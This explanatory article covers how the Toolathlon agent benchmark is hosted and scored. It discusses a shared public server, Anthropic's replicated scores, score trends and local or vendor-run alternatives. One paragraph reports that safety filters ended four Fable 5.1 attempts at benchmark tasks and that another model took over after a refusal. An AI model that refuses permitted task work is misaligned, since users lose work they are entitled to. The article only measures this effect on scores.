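Each task has its own container for the agent's files, but not its own copy of every application. Li and colleagues instruct testers to start Canvas, the mail server and the other local applications before the run, and to restart them before each new formal run. Within a run, tasks that use the same application rely on setup scripts and separate courses, mailboxes or shops to avoid interfering with each other.

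Testers can run several complete sets of local applications on one machine by giving each set different names and network ports, but this doesn't duplicate the remote accounts. Two sets that use the same Notion workspace or Google account could still interfere with each other, so remote services can limit parallel testing even when the machine has memory to spare.

### A public server with the accounts ready

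Besides the accounts and tokens, testers who host Toolathlon themselves need a Linux machine with direct internet access. They also have to start the local applications and run a script that checks all the MCP servers. One expired token can break every task that depends on it.

To address this problem, Li and colleagues opened a public server in November 2025 with all the accounts already set up. According to EvalScope's *Toolathlon Official Service Wrapper*, the tester supplies the model and chooses the tasks, while the server runs the applications, operates the agent and scores the result. In "public" mode, the tester sends an access key and the server calls the model directly. In "private" mode, the server passes each request back to the tester's computer, so the key stays there and the model doesn't need a public address.

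The server runs one job at a time and rejects new ones while it is busy. If every full run took 70 minutes, the server could complete at most 20 a day, enough to test six models three times each. One benefit of this restriction is that agents from two laboratories can't edit the same spreadsheet at once.

The public server also limits use by internet address. According to EvalScope, it refuses further jobs once a tester has submitted three jobs and used 180 minutes of running time within 24 hours. With 70-minute runs, a tester would pass 180 minutes during the third run, so one address can complete one standard three-run test a day. EvalScope recommends the public server for quick trials and debugging, and a dedicated or self-hosted one for regular use. Li and colleagues may also provide a dedicated server to frequent users for free.

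A shared server makes scores easier to compare because every model works with the same accounts, agent software and evaluators, and task fixes reach everyone at the same time. Laboratories that run private copies might use different versions of a task or give their agents different amounts of memory.

However, outside testers have to trust one research group. They can't inspect the Google account before a run or confirm that the last reset worked. If an incorrect setting in that account breaks five tasks, every laboratory will get a similarly low score, and the agreement will make the score look reliable. The server also receives the agent's prompts, replies and tool results in both modes, which a company may not want to share when testing an unreleased model.

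### What a second copy revealed

Anthropic built its own testing system for Toolathlon-Verified, a corrected version of Toolathlon that Li and colleagues released in June 2026 after people reviewed its instructions, answers and evaluators. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July, Anthropic reports using byte-for-byte the same tasks and evaluators. To check its copy, it replayed recorded attempts that Li and colleagues had published. It also saved the financial data from live services, so that later changes in the data wouldn't affect its scores, and fixed the versions of its container images.

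Anthropic's scores were still higher than those on the official leaderboard:

| Model | Official leaderboard | Official score without empty attempts | Anthropic's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 73.4% | 74.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 78.9% | 79.9% |

Anthropic attributes the difference to empty attempts, in which the official software produced no record of any action. Sonnet 5 had 8 empty attempts out of 324 and Opus 4.8 had 11, all of which the leaderboard counted as failures. The middle column excludes them, so Sonnet 5's 232 successes are out of 316 attempts. This explains more than half of the difference for each model. The remaining gaps of 1.3 points and 1.0 point are small enough to be due to chance.

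Anthropic has an interest in high scores for its own models, but anyone can check this arithmetic. Whether to exclude the empty attempts depends on their cause, which the system card doesn't give. The model shouldn't lose points if the testing software crashed, but a failure may be fair if the model returned something the software couldn't read. A leaderboard that reported empty attempts separately would let readers make that distinction.

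Some problems remained in Anthropic's copy. At least one evaluator still used the old name of a code repository after its owner had renamed it. Anthropic left such faults alone because they affected every model in the same way. That keeps the comparison fair, but even a perfect agent might not reach 100%.

### How scores have changed

The table compares Toolathlon's best score at its release with some later scores.

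| Date | Version | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Original | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 38.6% |
| December 2025 | Original | MiniMax-M2.1 | 40.7% |
| March 2026 | Original | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.8% |
| March 2026 | Original | GPT-5.4, highest effort | 54.6% |
| July 2026 | Verified | Claude Opus 5 | 80.6% |
| September 2026 | Verified | Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.8% |

The December and March scores come from the leaderboard kept by Li and colleagues, and the July and September scores from Anthropic's own copy. MiniMax-M2.1, an open model, passed October's best score within two months.

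It is unclear exactly how much of the rise from 54.6% to 80.6% came from better models, because the tasks changed too. To separate the two effects, someone would need to run the same model on the original and verified versions in the same week.

The ranking of the latest models is also uncertain. Claude Opus 5 completed 79 tasks in all three runs and another 15 in one or two of them. Applying the earlier estimate of chance variation to those 15 tasks gives a standard deviation of about 2.1 points for one run, or 1.2 for an average of three. Opus 5's lead of 0.7 points over Opus 4.8 is therefore very weak evidence that it performs better.

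Fable 5.1's lower score is partly due to its safeguards. Anthropic reports in the model's system card that safety filters ended four of the 324 attempts, which counted as failures. Had all four succeeded, the score would have been 79.0%. In another 11 attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 took over after a refusal and did some or all of the work. To compare the models apart from their safeguards, testers would need to run both with the same filters.

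### Replacing the remaining remote services

Eigent AI's *Toolathlon-GYM* uses no remote services while the agent is working. It has 503 tasks and 25 MCP servers, which work on invented data in a local PostgreSQL database. Eigent AI kept Toolathlon's task format, evaluation framework and tool interfaces, but the tasks are different from the original 108, so scores on the two benchmarks aren't comparable.

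With all the data in one database, testers can reset many applications by restoring a single saved copy. A stored share price also stays the same until someone edits it.

A simulated API can have the same interface as the real service but behave differently. In Google Sheets, a cell with a formula shows the result and updates it when someone edits the numbers it uses. A database that stores each cell as text won't do this unless a developer adds the calculation. Without that calculation, an agent that writes a total as a formula might fail, while one that types in the number passes. On the real service, the formula would usually be the better choice because the total would stay correct after later edits.

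The tool interfaces match, so researchers could measure how much such details matter by rebuilding some of the original Toolathlon tasks in the local database and running a paired test.

A benchmark can make office work difficult for agents without using live services. AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, puts agents in an invented company with simulated versions of 47 applications, including Slack and Google's office software. The agent has to find the right functions, follow company policies and ignore misleading information. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% on AutomationBench and 77.8% on Toolathlon-Verified. The tasks are different, so this gap doesn't show that simulations are harder than real services.

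### Test copies from the software company

A middle option is to use a separate copy of a commercial product that its vendor runs for testing. Agents use the real software, but the data can be invented, so an agent can delete a customer record without harming a business. WorkArena, which ServiceNow researchers published in 2024, uses such a copy of the company's workplace platform to test agents on filling in forms, filtering lists and ordering equipment from a catalogue. CRMArena, which Salesforce researchers published later that year, puts invented customer records into a Salesforce environment and has agents answer questions about them.

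Answering CRMArena's questions does not change any data, so many tests can share one environment. WorkArena's agents, however, place orders that testers have to remove. The testers administer the test copy, so they can create users and delete records with a script, which gives them more control than they would have over a live shopping site.

They still can't treat the copy like a container. The vendor controls the program and decides when to upgrade it, so a form may change between two tests. Deleting records may also leave traces, as it can on other remote services. A new copy would avoid these traces, but only if the vendor supplies it quickly enough.

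Suppose a new copy takes 21 minutes to prepare and each attempt takes seven minutes. To keep one agent busy, testers would need four copies in rotation, one in use and three in preparation. Ten agents would need 40. If the vendor allowed each tester only one copy, the agent would work for seven minutes and wait for 21, and 108 attempts would take about 50 hours.

*Toolathlon mvp* describes a program that runs Toolathlon tasks in temporary remote sandboxes supplied by an outside company, Klavis AI. For each task, the program obtains the sandboxes, adds the credentials, runs the agent and evaluates the result. Testers can replace the agent software without changing the other steps. Using Klavis AI's sandboxes means testers don't have to maintain the machines, but they depend on the company to provide the same starting conditions each time.
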